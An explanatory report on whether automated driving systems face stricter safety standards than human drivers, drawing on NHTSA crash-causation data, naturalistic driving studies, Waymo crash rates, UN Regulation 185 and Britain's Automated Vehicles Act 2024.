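# Are automated driving systems held to a higher standard than human drivers?

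## What is being compared, and what counts as a standard?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of the driving in a vehicle, without human supervision, within stated conditions. The most familiar examples are in robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People still do nearly all the driving on public roads, and they crash mostly because they miss something or make a bad decision. An ADS does not get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, though it can fail in ways that people don't. Regulators, courts and the public have to decide how safe an ADS must be before it is allowed on the road, and a common complaint is that they ask more of it than of people. Whether that complaint is fair depends on which human drivers the ADS is compared with and on what "standard" means.

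### Driver assistance and automated driving

In 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the six levels that the industry usually uses to describe driving automation. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the person watches the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in stated conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times for which its makers designed it. A Level 5 system, which nobody has built, would drive under all conditions.

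The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout of SAE's chart, labels Level 2 and below "You are driving", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and Level 3 and above "You are not driving", even in the driver's seat. Systems at Level 2 and below are driver assistance, including General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which are both Level 2. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task.

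An SAE level describes who is driving at a given moment, and therefore whose record a crash belongs to. It is not a safety rating, so a Level 4 car is not necessarily safer than a Level 2 car. *Automated driving*, an older SAE summary of the scheme, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and adds that one vehicle may have features at several levels. When a Level 2 car runs into a parked truck, the person in the seat is the driver, so the crash reflects human supervision as much as software. For the same reason, researchers separate rider-only miles, which an ADS drives with no human driver in the vehicle, from test miles with an employee ready to take the wheel.

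Waymo, a Level 4 operator owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had opened its driverless cars to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026) puts its fleet at over 4,000 vehicles and its ridership at more than 500,000 rides a week. In November, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Zoox, backed by Amazon, is one of several other operators. Its new Los Angeles service carries only staff, families and friends for now (TrustList, *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica*).

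### Errors, skill and reliability

The standard American terms for driver error come from crash investigators. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, visited the scenes of a sample of 5,470 crashes and assigned each a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the events leading to the crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) sorts drivers' failures into types.

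A recognition error is a failure to notice a hazard in time because of distraction, inattention or poor looking. For example, a driver turning left at a traffic light glances at the oncoming lane but does not see the tow truck in it. In a decision error, the driver notices the hazard but decides badly, such as by taking a bend too fast despite knowing it is sharp, or by misjudging the gap to an oncoming car. In a performance error, the driver makes the right choice but handles the car badly. A wheel might drop off the edge of the road, for instance, and the driver steers back too hard and spins the car. This category is the closest to a lack of skill. NHTSA's investigators also used a "non-performance" category for drivers who were no longer really driving, most often because they had fallen asleep.

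These labels describe what went wrong in the last seconds before a crash, but they explain little about why the driver was in that state. The left turn above is adapted from a worked example in the *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006) by FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking. In the original, the driver who turned had been drinking and was tired. The tow-truck driver was in a hurry and talking to a passenger, and the truck had a defective tail light. Investigators recorded all of this as "associated factors", without judging whether any of it contributed, and coded inadequate surveillance, a recognition error, as the single critical reason for the crash. The alcohol does not appear in the final table. NHTSA likewise warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault.

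Answering that deeper question requires distinguishing skill, which is what a driver can do, from reliability, which is how consistently the driver does it. Traffic researchers have long drawn a similar distinction. Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991), a textbook chapter by Leonard Evans, uses "performance" for a driver's perceptual and motor abilities and "behavior" for what the driver actually does. Reaction time is part of performance, while choosing a speed or deciding to drive after four drinks is behavior. NHTSA uses the first term more narrowly, and in its scheme a "performance error" means only bad handling.

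More skilled drivers do not necessarily crash less. The chapter describes a 1974 study in which Williams and O'Neill obtained the names of national racing licence holders from the Sports Car Club of America and compared their road records in Florida, New York and Texas with those of ordinary drivers of the same sex and similar age. The racing drivers did worse in all 12 comparisons of crashes and traffic violations per year, mostly by a wide margin. They also drove more, but the extra distance did not account for all of the gap. The study does not establish whether skill leads people to drive harder or whether racing attracts people who would have driven hard anyway.

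Evans explains this by saying that ordinary driving is "self-paced": drivers set the difficulty of their own task, and may use any extra ability to go faster or overtake in heavier traffic. Skill seems to matter more when someone else sets the pace. Among Helsinki bus and streetcar drivers, who keep to a timetable, scores on tests of ability correlated closely with crash rates. A study in Calgary found something similar, but a study of British bus drivers found no statistically significant effect. An ADS is arguably closer to the bus driver than to the racer, because engineers fix its speeds and following distances and it has no motive to hurry.

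Lee reaches much the same view in *Fifty Years of Driving Safety Research*, a 2008 review of the field, writing that driving safety "depends more on behavior than on performance". Young drivers do better than older ones on visual and motor tests, yet drivers aged 16 to 19 are involved in severe crashes at ten times the rate per mile of drivers in their forties. Some of this gap reflects a lack of a different skill, because novices are poor at spotting hazards before they develop. But even a driver who has all of these skills is protected only when using them.

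Calls for "precision" in automated driving make most sense as calls for consistency across rare situations, and have little to do with how finely a car steers. A car that holds its lane to the centimetre but misreads a police officer's hand signals is not precise in this sense. This consistency is especially important for large fleets because they meet rare situations often. If an odd situation arises on one ride in 100,000, a person might drive for a lifetime without meeting it, but a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week will meet it about five times a week.

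### Counting crashes by the mile

A few thousand robotaxis drive far fewer miles than a nation of human drivers, so researchers compare the number of events per mile driven rather than raw totals. Deaths are usually reported per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths in the United States in 2025 over roughly 3.32 trillion miles, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about one death every 91 million miles, a distance that would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year about 9,000 years to cover.

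The figure is a projection, and NHTSA will revise it slightly. The 2024 rate was 1.19. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of November 2026 gives the newest number, 1.02 for January to June. That number isn't comparable with a full-year rate, because the rate is usually higher in the second half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. The rate varies much more by place than by season. The 2025 estimates run from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, more than a threefold difference within one country under broadly similar rules. A human benchmark, the human crash rate against which researchers measure an ADS, therefore has to come from comparable roads. The national rate combines driving on rural highways at night, which a robotaxi may never do, with driving on city streets at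 noon.

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so a rate per million miles suits them better. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. At the national average for human drivers, about half a death would be expected over the same distance, so a record of that length provides useful evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths.

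Even specialists can easily confuse rates per million miles with rates per 100 million miles. Lee, for example, gives the US road death rate for 2000 as 1.53 "per million miles", which is a hundred times too high.

The numerator of a crash rate needs as much care as the denominator. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how the researchers arrived at the number 64. Companies had reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, some as minor as a scraped undercarriage in a parking-lot entrance. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them, and excluded the rest. Human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, so comparing the two sets of reports without adjustment makes human drivers look safer by comparison than they are.

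### Three senses of "standard"

An outcome standard requires certain results, such as fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. A conduct standard requires certain behaviour in each situation, such as stopping at a red light or giving way to a pedestrian, whether or not anyone gets hurt. An evidence standard specifies how much proof someone must produce before and while the driver is on the road.

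A driver can fail a standard of conduct without failing one based on outcomes. Suppose a school bus has stopped on a two-lane street with its red lights flashing, and the law requires traffic in both directions to wait. A car passes the bus at 15 miles an hour, and nobody is hurt because no child happens to step out. The car's crash rate falls slightly, since it has added miles without a crash, but the driver has still failed to drive as the law requires. This is true whether the driver is a person or an ADS.

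An ADS can also be in a crash without doing anything wrong. If it is waiting at a red light and an inattentive driver hits it from behind, the crash still goes into any count of crashes involving its fleet.

Before our car reached the bus, the grounds for expecting it to stop depended on whether a person or an ADS was driving. A person would have had a licence, which rests on a short test that probably included no school bus. If an ADS was driving, its makers could have tested it on thousands of simulated school buses and put the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whether the law requires them to do so is a separate question.

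Evidence standards can also be strict in one respect and lax in another. Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes with any property damage, whereas ordinary drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. But IIHS points out that the companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies, and most of what researchers know about driverless safety is about Waymo.

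Finally, whether the standard is "higher" depends on which human driver is used for comparison. The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and sixteen-year-olds driving with a group of friends. Lawmakers tend to have in mind a careful, competent driver who is sober, attentive and law-abiding, and who is safer than that average. An ADS could comfortably beat the benchmark and still drive worse than the person the law describes.

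## What do human drivers get wrong when they crash?

The human benchmark is an average over every kind of bad driving, so it helps to know which kinds do the most harm. One large American survey is good evidence that failures of car control cause a minority of crashes, and weaker evidence that inattention causes most of them. The survey also provides much of the support for the common view that people crash because they are not paying attention or choose badly, and hardly ever because they cannot handle a car. Its investigators assigned the immediate reason for 94% of crashes to a driver, but that does not justify putting 94% of the blame on drivers.

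### How investigators coded 5,471 crashes

For NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, researchers monitored police and ambulance radio in a sample of areas across the country and tried to reach each crash before the police had cleared it. At the scene they interviewed drivers, passengers and witnesses, examined the road and the outside of the vehicles, and recorded at least 600 items of information. Statisticians weighted the 5,471 crashes (5,470 in a later summary) to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

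For each crash, the researchers looked for the "critical event", which made the collision unavoidable for a driver of reasonable skill. They normally chose one critical reason for that event and listed any associated factors separately. In one case, a woman in a Ford Taurus turned left at night across the path of a Honda. She thought she had time, but headlight glare obscured her view of the other car. The researchers coded the turn as the critical event, her misjudgement of the gap as the critical reason, and the glare as an associated factor. The Honda's driver had been talking to a passenger and assumed the Taurus would stop, but the researchers assigned no critical reason to his car.

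They assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes (give or take about two percentage points), to a vehicle in 2%, and to the road or weather in 2%. They could not tell in the remaining 2%. NHTSA's 2015 summary, by the statistician Santokh Singh, divides the crashes assigned to drivers by type of error. Singh's percentages are shares of those crashes, so the table below also gives shares of all crashes. The examples come from the 2008 report, whose totals differ slightly.

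| Type of error | Share of crashes assigned to drivers | Share of all crashes | Commonest forms, as shares of crashes assigned to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | 39% | Inadequate surveillance (20%), distraction inside the car (11%) |
| Decision | 33% | 31% | Too fast for conditions (8%), too fast for a bend (5%) |
| Performance | 11% | 10% | Overcorrecting (5%), poor directional control (5%) |
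| Non-performance | 7% | 7% | Asleep (3%), heart attack or other physical impairment (2%) |
| Other | 8% | 7% | |

Handling errors are clearly the smaller problem, but recognition errors include more than inattention. About half of them are inadequate surveillance, which covers drivers who never looked as well as those who checked a junction carefully and still missed a motorcycle. Distraction inside or outside the car and daydreaming together account for only about 18% of the crashes assigned to drivers, and going too fast for the conditions or for a bend accounts for 13%.

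The survey covers only certain American crashes. Researchers did not attend crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., so they missed many of the hours when people drive drunk or fall asleep at the wheel. They investigated a crash only if an ambulance had gone to the scene and at least one car needed towing, which excluded most minor crashes. Few of the crashes were fatal, and less than 1% of the drivers died. The fieldwork also ended in 2007, before most drivers had a smartphone.

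### Why 94% is not a share of blame

NHTSA warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault, and one case illustrates the difference. On a wet afternoon, the driver of a 1997 Isuzu pickup was climbing a curving urban highway when she accelerated to pass a minivan. She felt the rear end slip, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. The two rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. NHTSA used the crash to illustrate "vehicle deficiency" for Congress, but the researchers coded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions". The crash is therefore part of the 94%, with the worn tyres recorded as an associated factor.

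Researchers assigned the critical reason to the road instead of the driver only when the road had a serious problem. In another of NHTSA's examples, a woman drove past a stop sign and into the side of a Honda because leaves and branches completely covered the sign. The researchers attributed the crash to the road, though they also noted that she was thinking about an appointment.

Problems with roads and vehicles were much more common than the critical reasons suggest. Researchers assigned 2% of crashes to the road or weather and 2% to vehicles, but they recorded at least one road-related factor, usually a wet or slippery surface, for 16% of vehicles, and at least one defect or other adverse vehicle condition for about 7%. The larger figures are shares of vehicles rather than crashes, and a recorded factor did not necessarily contribute to the crash.

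The rule for choosing a critical reason explains much of this gap. A critical reason is often the last failure before the crash, and the driver is usually the last person with a chance to prevent it. Many safety researchers prefer to think of an accident as a combination of failures. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, for example, harm occurs only when holes in every layer of protection line up. The pickup might have stayed on the road with better tyres, a slower driver or a surface with more grip, but calling the crash a driver error directs attention only to the driver's speed.

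People do use the 94% figure in the way NHTSA warns against. One Maine resident attached NHTSA's 2015 summary to written testimony on a state bill, arguing that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data showed vehicle inspections make roads safer. But Singh notes that the researchers never inspected vehicles in detail and mostly inferred defects from externally visible parts, such as tyres. The survey therefore cannot show how often hidden faults contributed to crashes.

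Replacing the driver with a machine would prevent 94% of crashes only if the machine made none of the same errors and introduced no new ones. IIHS has since reanalysed the survey to estimate which errors automation would remove.

### Distraction on camera

Investigators who arrive after a crash depend heavily on what drivers remember and are willing to admit. A naturalistic driving study avoids this by recording volunteers during their normal driving. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes the largest such study of ordinary cars at the time. Researchers put cameras, radar and other sensors in the vehicles of more than 3,500 people in six parts of the United States. Each person took part for one to two years, and together they drove more than 35 million miles.

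In 2016, Dingus, Guo and colleagues, in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, analysed 905 crashes from this project that caused injury or property damage, excluding minor tyre and kerb strikes. A driver-related factor, such as error, impairment, fatigue or distraction, was present in nearly 90% of the crashes analysed. This is close to the 94% figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because "present" is a looser test than "critical reason" and several factors could be present in the same crash.

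The video also shows what drivers do when they do not crash. Analysts looked for distracting activities from five seconds before the event that triggered each crash to one second after it. They did the same for nearly 20,000 randomly selected clips of ordinary driving. The odds ratio for an activity such as texting is (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*), where *a* is the number of crashes that involved texting, *b* is the number that involved no distracting activity, and *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers of ordinary clips. A ratio of 2 means, roughly, that the activity is associated with twice the risk of crashing.

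By this measure, distraction as a whole doubled the risk of a crash. Likelier's digest of the paper gives odds ratios of 2.2 for talking on a handheld phone, 6.1 for texting and 12.2 for dialling. According to Virginia Tech, driving well above the speed limit multiplied the risk by about 13, and being visibly angry, sad or agitated multiplied it by nearly 10. By contrast, *Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016), a short account by a co-author of the study, lists applying makeup and dealing with a child in the back seat as benign or even protective.

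Distraction was a factor in 68.3% of the crashes, according to Likelier, but it did not necessarily cause all of them, because drivers are distracted so much of the time. If drivers were distracted for half of their driving, and distraction doubled their risk, two of every three crashes would happen during distracted driving, which is close to the observed 68%. But one of those two would have happened even if the driver had been attentive, since attentive drivers also crash. Distraction would therefore explain about one crash in three.

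Even this estimate of the risk of talking on a phone may be too high. In *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, Young (2017) reanalysed a later version of the data and found two biases. Many of the drivers on the phone were also doing something else, such as adjusting a device, while the comparison group was only driving. The original analysis also included crashes in which drivers made other errors, such as speeding. After Young corrected for both biases, the odds ratio for talking fell below 1. Combined with earlier studies, it was 0.72, which would mean that drivers who were talking crashed less than others.

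The first correction is hard to fault. The second is more debatable, because distraction may be what leads a driver to run a stop sign and crash, so excluding such cases could hide part of the harm. Young's pooled result also covers only conversation, so it does not show that texting is safe. But Young found the same biases in all of the study's estimates for distracting activities, so "about a third" is better read as a rough upper estimate than as a precise share.

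IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* reports that the measured effect of distraction varied greatly depending on which crashes researchers included. Most of the filmed crashes were minor, so the findings may not apply to fatal ones.

### Why police reports miss distraction

Police recorded distraction in only 12% of the crashes reported to them in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026). This differs from the video study's figure partly because the video analysts could count any distracting activity in view, whether or not it was related to the crash. The video study also included some crashes that nobody reported to the police.

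NHTSA gives reasons to think that police miss a lot of distraction. Officers arrive after the crash and may have only the driver's account, and few drivers volunteer that they were texting. If the driver died, there may be no witnesses. Some police forms have no box for distraction, so the officer has to mention it in the written description. Police can also overcount distraction, since looking at a street sign may count as an "external distraction" even though reading signs is part of driving.

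More thorough investigations attribute more crashes to inattention. NHTSA cites in-depth studies of fatal crashes in Norway between 2011 and 2015, which found that inattention by at-fault drivers contributed to almost a third of them. An analysis based on naturalistic driving data attributed 29% of crashes and 10,546 deaths in the United States in 2019 to distraction. Both estimates are close to the rough calculation above, but the American one is not fully independent of it because it uses the same kind of video evidence.

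The trend in phone use also raises doubts about the police figures. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026) found that the share of drivers visibly handling a device rose from 3.0% in 2023 to 4.5% in 2024. Yet police attributed 8% of road deaths to crashes involving distraction every year from 2020 to 2024. Deaths in crashes with a recorded phone distraction rose only from 406 in 2023 to 437 in 2024.

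### Alcohol, speed and fatigue in fatal crashes

Fatal crashes follow a different pattern from crashes in general, mainly because of alcohol. Of the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024, 11,904, or 30%, died in crashes involving at least one driver at or above the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood (NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026)). Drivers in fatal crashes were three times as likely to be over that limit at night as during the day. The crash causation survey was poorly suited to showing alcohol's role because it stopped at midnight and did not include drunkenness as a critical reason.

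The alcohol figure is partly an estimate, because police and medical examiners do not test everyone. In NHTSA's state-by-state edition, only 36% of drivers in fatal crashes had known test results, ranging from 8% in Mississippi to 86% in Montana. The agency estimates the rest statistically, so alcohol is not undercounted the way distraction is. But the figure leaves out drivers impaired only by other drugs and those who drank but were below the limit.

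Speeding is about as common in fatal crashes as alcohol, and some crashes involve both. According to NHTSA, about 29% of traffic deaths in 2023 were in crashes involving speeding. The official count for distraction is much lower, at 3,208 deaths in 2024, or 8% of the total.

Drowsiness was recorded in a little over 600 deaths in 2023, or less than 2%. This is almost certainly much too low, because there is no roadside test for tiredness and a crash tends to wake the driver up. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving* (2018) found drowsiness in about one crash in ten, using the same in-car video as Dingus and colleagues. Analysts reviewed the last three minutes before each crash, or the last minute if they had less footage, and classed a driver as drowsy if the eyes were closed in at least 12% of frames. They counted the eyes as closed when the lids covered more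 than 80% of the pupil.

According to official figures, alcohol, distraction and drowsiness together account for at most about 40% of crash deaths. The share is lower if some crashes involved more than one of these factors.

Correcting for undercounting brings the total closer to half. If distraction is involved in 29% of deaths rather than 8%, and is equally common in crashes with and without a drunk driver, then alcohol or distraction is involved in about 50% (1 − 0.70 × 0.71). Adding drowsiness at 10%, on the same assumption, raises the total to about 55%. If drunk drivers are also more likely to be tired or distracted, these factors overlap more and the total is lower. Including other drugs would raise it.

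These sums also count crashes that might have happened anyway, such as when someone rear-ends a drunk driver waiting at a red light. So "about half" is a fair summary, and "most" overstates the evidence. A large share of the other crashes involve sober, attentive drivers who chose to go too fast.

### Where skill matters

The survey's low figure for performance errors understates how often poor handling plays some part in a crash. In one case from NHTSA's report, a 22-year-old woman was driving a Chevrolet Trailblazer round a bend in the rain when it began to spin. She tried to steer out of the spin but failed, and the vehicle rolled over. The researchers recorded driving too fast for the conditions as the critical reason, and listed a performance error only as an associated factor, along with fatigue, inattention and inexperience with the vehicle.

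Across the whole survey, about one driver in eight made some performance error, roughly twice the share for whom such an error was the critical reason. The critical event is defined as the point at which a driver of reasonable skill can no longer avoid the crash, so a botched swerve after that point cannot be the critical reason. Performance errors do not always come from a lack of ability. About 23% of fatigued drivers made one, compared with 11% of those who were not fatigued, and many of the fatigued drivers who made errors may have controlled a car well when rested.

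Novices show the clearest gap in skill because they are poor at anticipating hazards. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars expects a child to follow. A novice may look straight at the ball but not expect the child, and so brake too late despite reacting quickly. An investigator could reasonably code this crash as inadequate surveillance or a decision error, so crashes caused by a lack of skill can be counted in categories that seem to describe carelessness.

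Young drivers are less skilled, and they are also more often distracted. Those aged 16 to 25 made up 29% of drivers in the survey but about 37% of those known to be doing something else inside the car, most often talking. Alcohol is also part of the problem. Among drivers aged 15 to 20 in fatal crashes in 2024, 20% were at or above the 0.08 limit, according to *Quick Facts 2024*, NHTSA's annual summary. That matches the figure for drivers of all ages, even though this group was too young to drink legally. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Environmental Factors and Driver Behaviors in Teen Driver Crashes* (2015) used video of thousands of teenagers' crashes to get details that police reports lack.

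Only 7% of drivers aged 75 or over in fatal crashes were at or above the legal alcohol limit, compared with 28% of those aged 21 to 24, and police recorded distraction for about 5% of the older group. Some older people no longer see well enough or judge quickly enough to turn safely across fast traffic, however careful they are. Older people are also more likely to die in a crash that a younger person would survive. Men over 65 were about 5% of drivers in the crash causation survey but roughly a quarter of the drivers who died. Their high death rate is therefore partly due to frailty and does not measure how badly they drive.

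### How far the premise holds

Most drivers who crash could physically have done what was needed to avoid it. Loss of control was the critical problem in about a tenth of the surveyed crashes, and some of those drivers were tired rather than unskilled. Better car handling alone would therefore not prevent most crashes.

Distraction probably explains no more than about a third of crashes. In many of the others, the driver was watching the road but misjudged a gap, assumed that someone else would stop or took a bend too fast. Paying more attention would not have helped a novice who did not know where to look. Drinking before a drive or speeding on an empty road at night is a choice rather than a lapse, and the driver has usually made it well before anything goes wrong.

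## What standard does the law set for human and automated drivers?

The law already forbids most of the lapses and bad choices that lead people to crash. British law compares drivers with a careful and competent driver, and American courts compare them with a reasonable person, but most drivers take a driving test only when they are learning. Britain and the United Nations have chosen nearly the same standard for automated driving systems, but manufacturers must show in advance that their systems meet it, which American federal law does not require.

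### What the law asks of people

A learner in Britain must read a number plate from 20 metres away, pass a theory test that includes video clips of developing hazards, and drive for about 40 minutes with an examiner. The learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but one serious fault means failure. Most people who pass never take another driving test. From the age of 70, drivers renew their licences every three years, mainly by declaring that they are fit to drive. American states set their own tests, which are often shorter.

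Human drivers must obey specific rules, such as speed limits, and meet a general standard of care. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below "what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". It is dangerous if it falls far below that level and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The standard applies to the driving itself, so both are offences even when nobody gets hurt. In injury claims, American courts similarly ask whether the driver took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances.

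A driver's lack of skill is not an excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a woman on her third driving lesson failed to straighten the wheel and hit a lamp post, injuring the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal judged her against a competent, experienced driver, although everyone in the car knew she was a beginner. Courts are more forgiving when a driver could not have known that anything was wrong. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver with an undiagnosed illness crashed into a shop because his blood sugar had fallen. The same court found that he had not been negligent, because he did not know his ability was impaired.

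Drivers mostly face enforcement after they crash, are stopped by police or are caught on camera. A British driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years normally loses their licence for at least six months, and a typical speeding offence adds three points. Most offences go undetected. In official British surveys of free-flowing traffic, more than 40% of cars have typically exceeded 30 mph limits, so many licensed drivers break at least one rule that a careful and competent driver would follow.

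### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving in two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The United States voted in favour, as did China, Japan and Europe, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

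There are two texts, Regulation 185 and the Global Technical Regulation, because each falls under a different treaty. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that use type approval, under which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply the Regulation must recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and it has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country should begin the process of adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides that it cannot.

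Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave treaty members six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

The central requirement is that an ADS deliver, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The January draft, which Consumer Reports (2026) quoted in comments to NHTSA, used the phrase "free from unreasonable safety risks". An ADS could meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, one that drove better than a careful person overall but regularly failed to detect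 wheelchair users would, on any sensible reading, pose an unreasonable risk.

Neither phrase specifies a number. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road, according to the meeting reports that accompany UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Auditors must examine the company's safety management system, its procedures for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the life of the ADS. The company must also support its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

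These duties continue after the vehicle goes on sale. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and any driving outside the system's operating conditions. The vehicle must record data for investigators, and its software may not change how it drives by learning on the road. Human drivers do not have to tell the authorities when they make an emergency stop or set off in fog too thick to drive in safely.

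The "competent and careful driver" standard is general enough to leave manufacturers considerable discretion. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks each company to explain how it defines such a driver, allowing for national differences. The company may compare its system with a model of a driver or with a list of good driving behaviours, and the guidance does not presume that either is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using quite different definitions. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison with a competent and careful driver as a foundation but argues that it is insufficient without objective criteria, because neither the manufacturer nor the regulator could establish whether a particular system complied.

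### Britain's Act and its ten draft principles

Britain has gone furthest in debating what the standard should be. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously and do so "safely and legally". The Act treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, even if it isn't zero. When judging safety, ministers must pay particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles.

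The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, contains a draft of that statement. The Act requires the principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim concerns how well the vehicles drive, and the second concerns safety outcomes across the country.

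The wording follows years of disagreement. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered three possible standards in their review:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Taken literally, the option based on a driver who is never at fault is the most demanding, because careful people occasionally cause crashes, and the option based on the average driver is the easiest to meet. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but agreed on little else, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed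 it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

The current government reopened the question in 2025 and has proposed the same standard. Its main argument is that the careful and competent driver is already better than average. Nobody who asked for a higher standard had defined one that a regulator could measure, and others had listed many of the behaviours they suggested as merely careful and competent. The department also worried that a stricter British rule would go beyond the UN text and delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The argument about delay is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that vehicles held to the lower standard would be safer than the drivers they replaced, which is what the standard is meant to ensure.

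The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large driverless fleets, so a company could not soon gather enough miles for a statistically sound result. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their collision data. Crash figures would also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road.

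The draft relies instead on ten principles, most of which describe behaviour. Several closely match what the law expects of human drivers, but a few have no real human equivalent.

| Draft principle for self-driving vehicles | Counterpart for human drivers |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Traffic law applies in full; ignoring the Code's advice is not an offence in itself, but a court can count it against the driver |
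| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Same duty |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Part of careful driving |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Part of careful driving |
| 5. Behave predictably | Part of careful driving |
| 6. Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group | None |
| 7. Interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk | Part of careful driving |
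| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Similar duty |
| 9. Drive autonomously only within the system's design limits | Partial: licence categories and rules on fitness to drive |
| 10. Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate | None; most visitors can drive in Britain for a year on a foreign licence |

The sixth principle goes well beyond the duty of a human driver, who must take care around cyclists but need not make them safer than they were before. The tenth also means that if companies compare an ADS with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so outperforming ordinary drivers would not be enough. The department cites evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less than average drivers in the United States, but cautions that the findings may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

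In the draft, the department expects that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. That seems likely, provided the listed behaviours cover whatever causes the machines to crash. But respondents drew up much of the list by describing good human drivers, and an ADS could behave well in every situation on it and still have a fault that no human has. Robotaxis might also attract people who would otherwise take a train, adding traffic and some crashes. The Act partly guards against these problems by requiring ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year.

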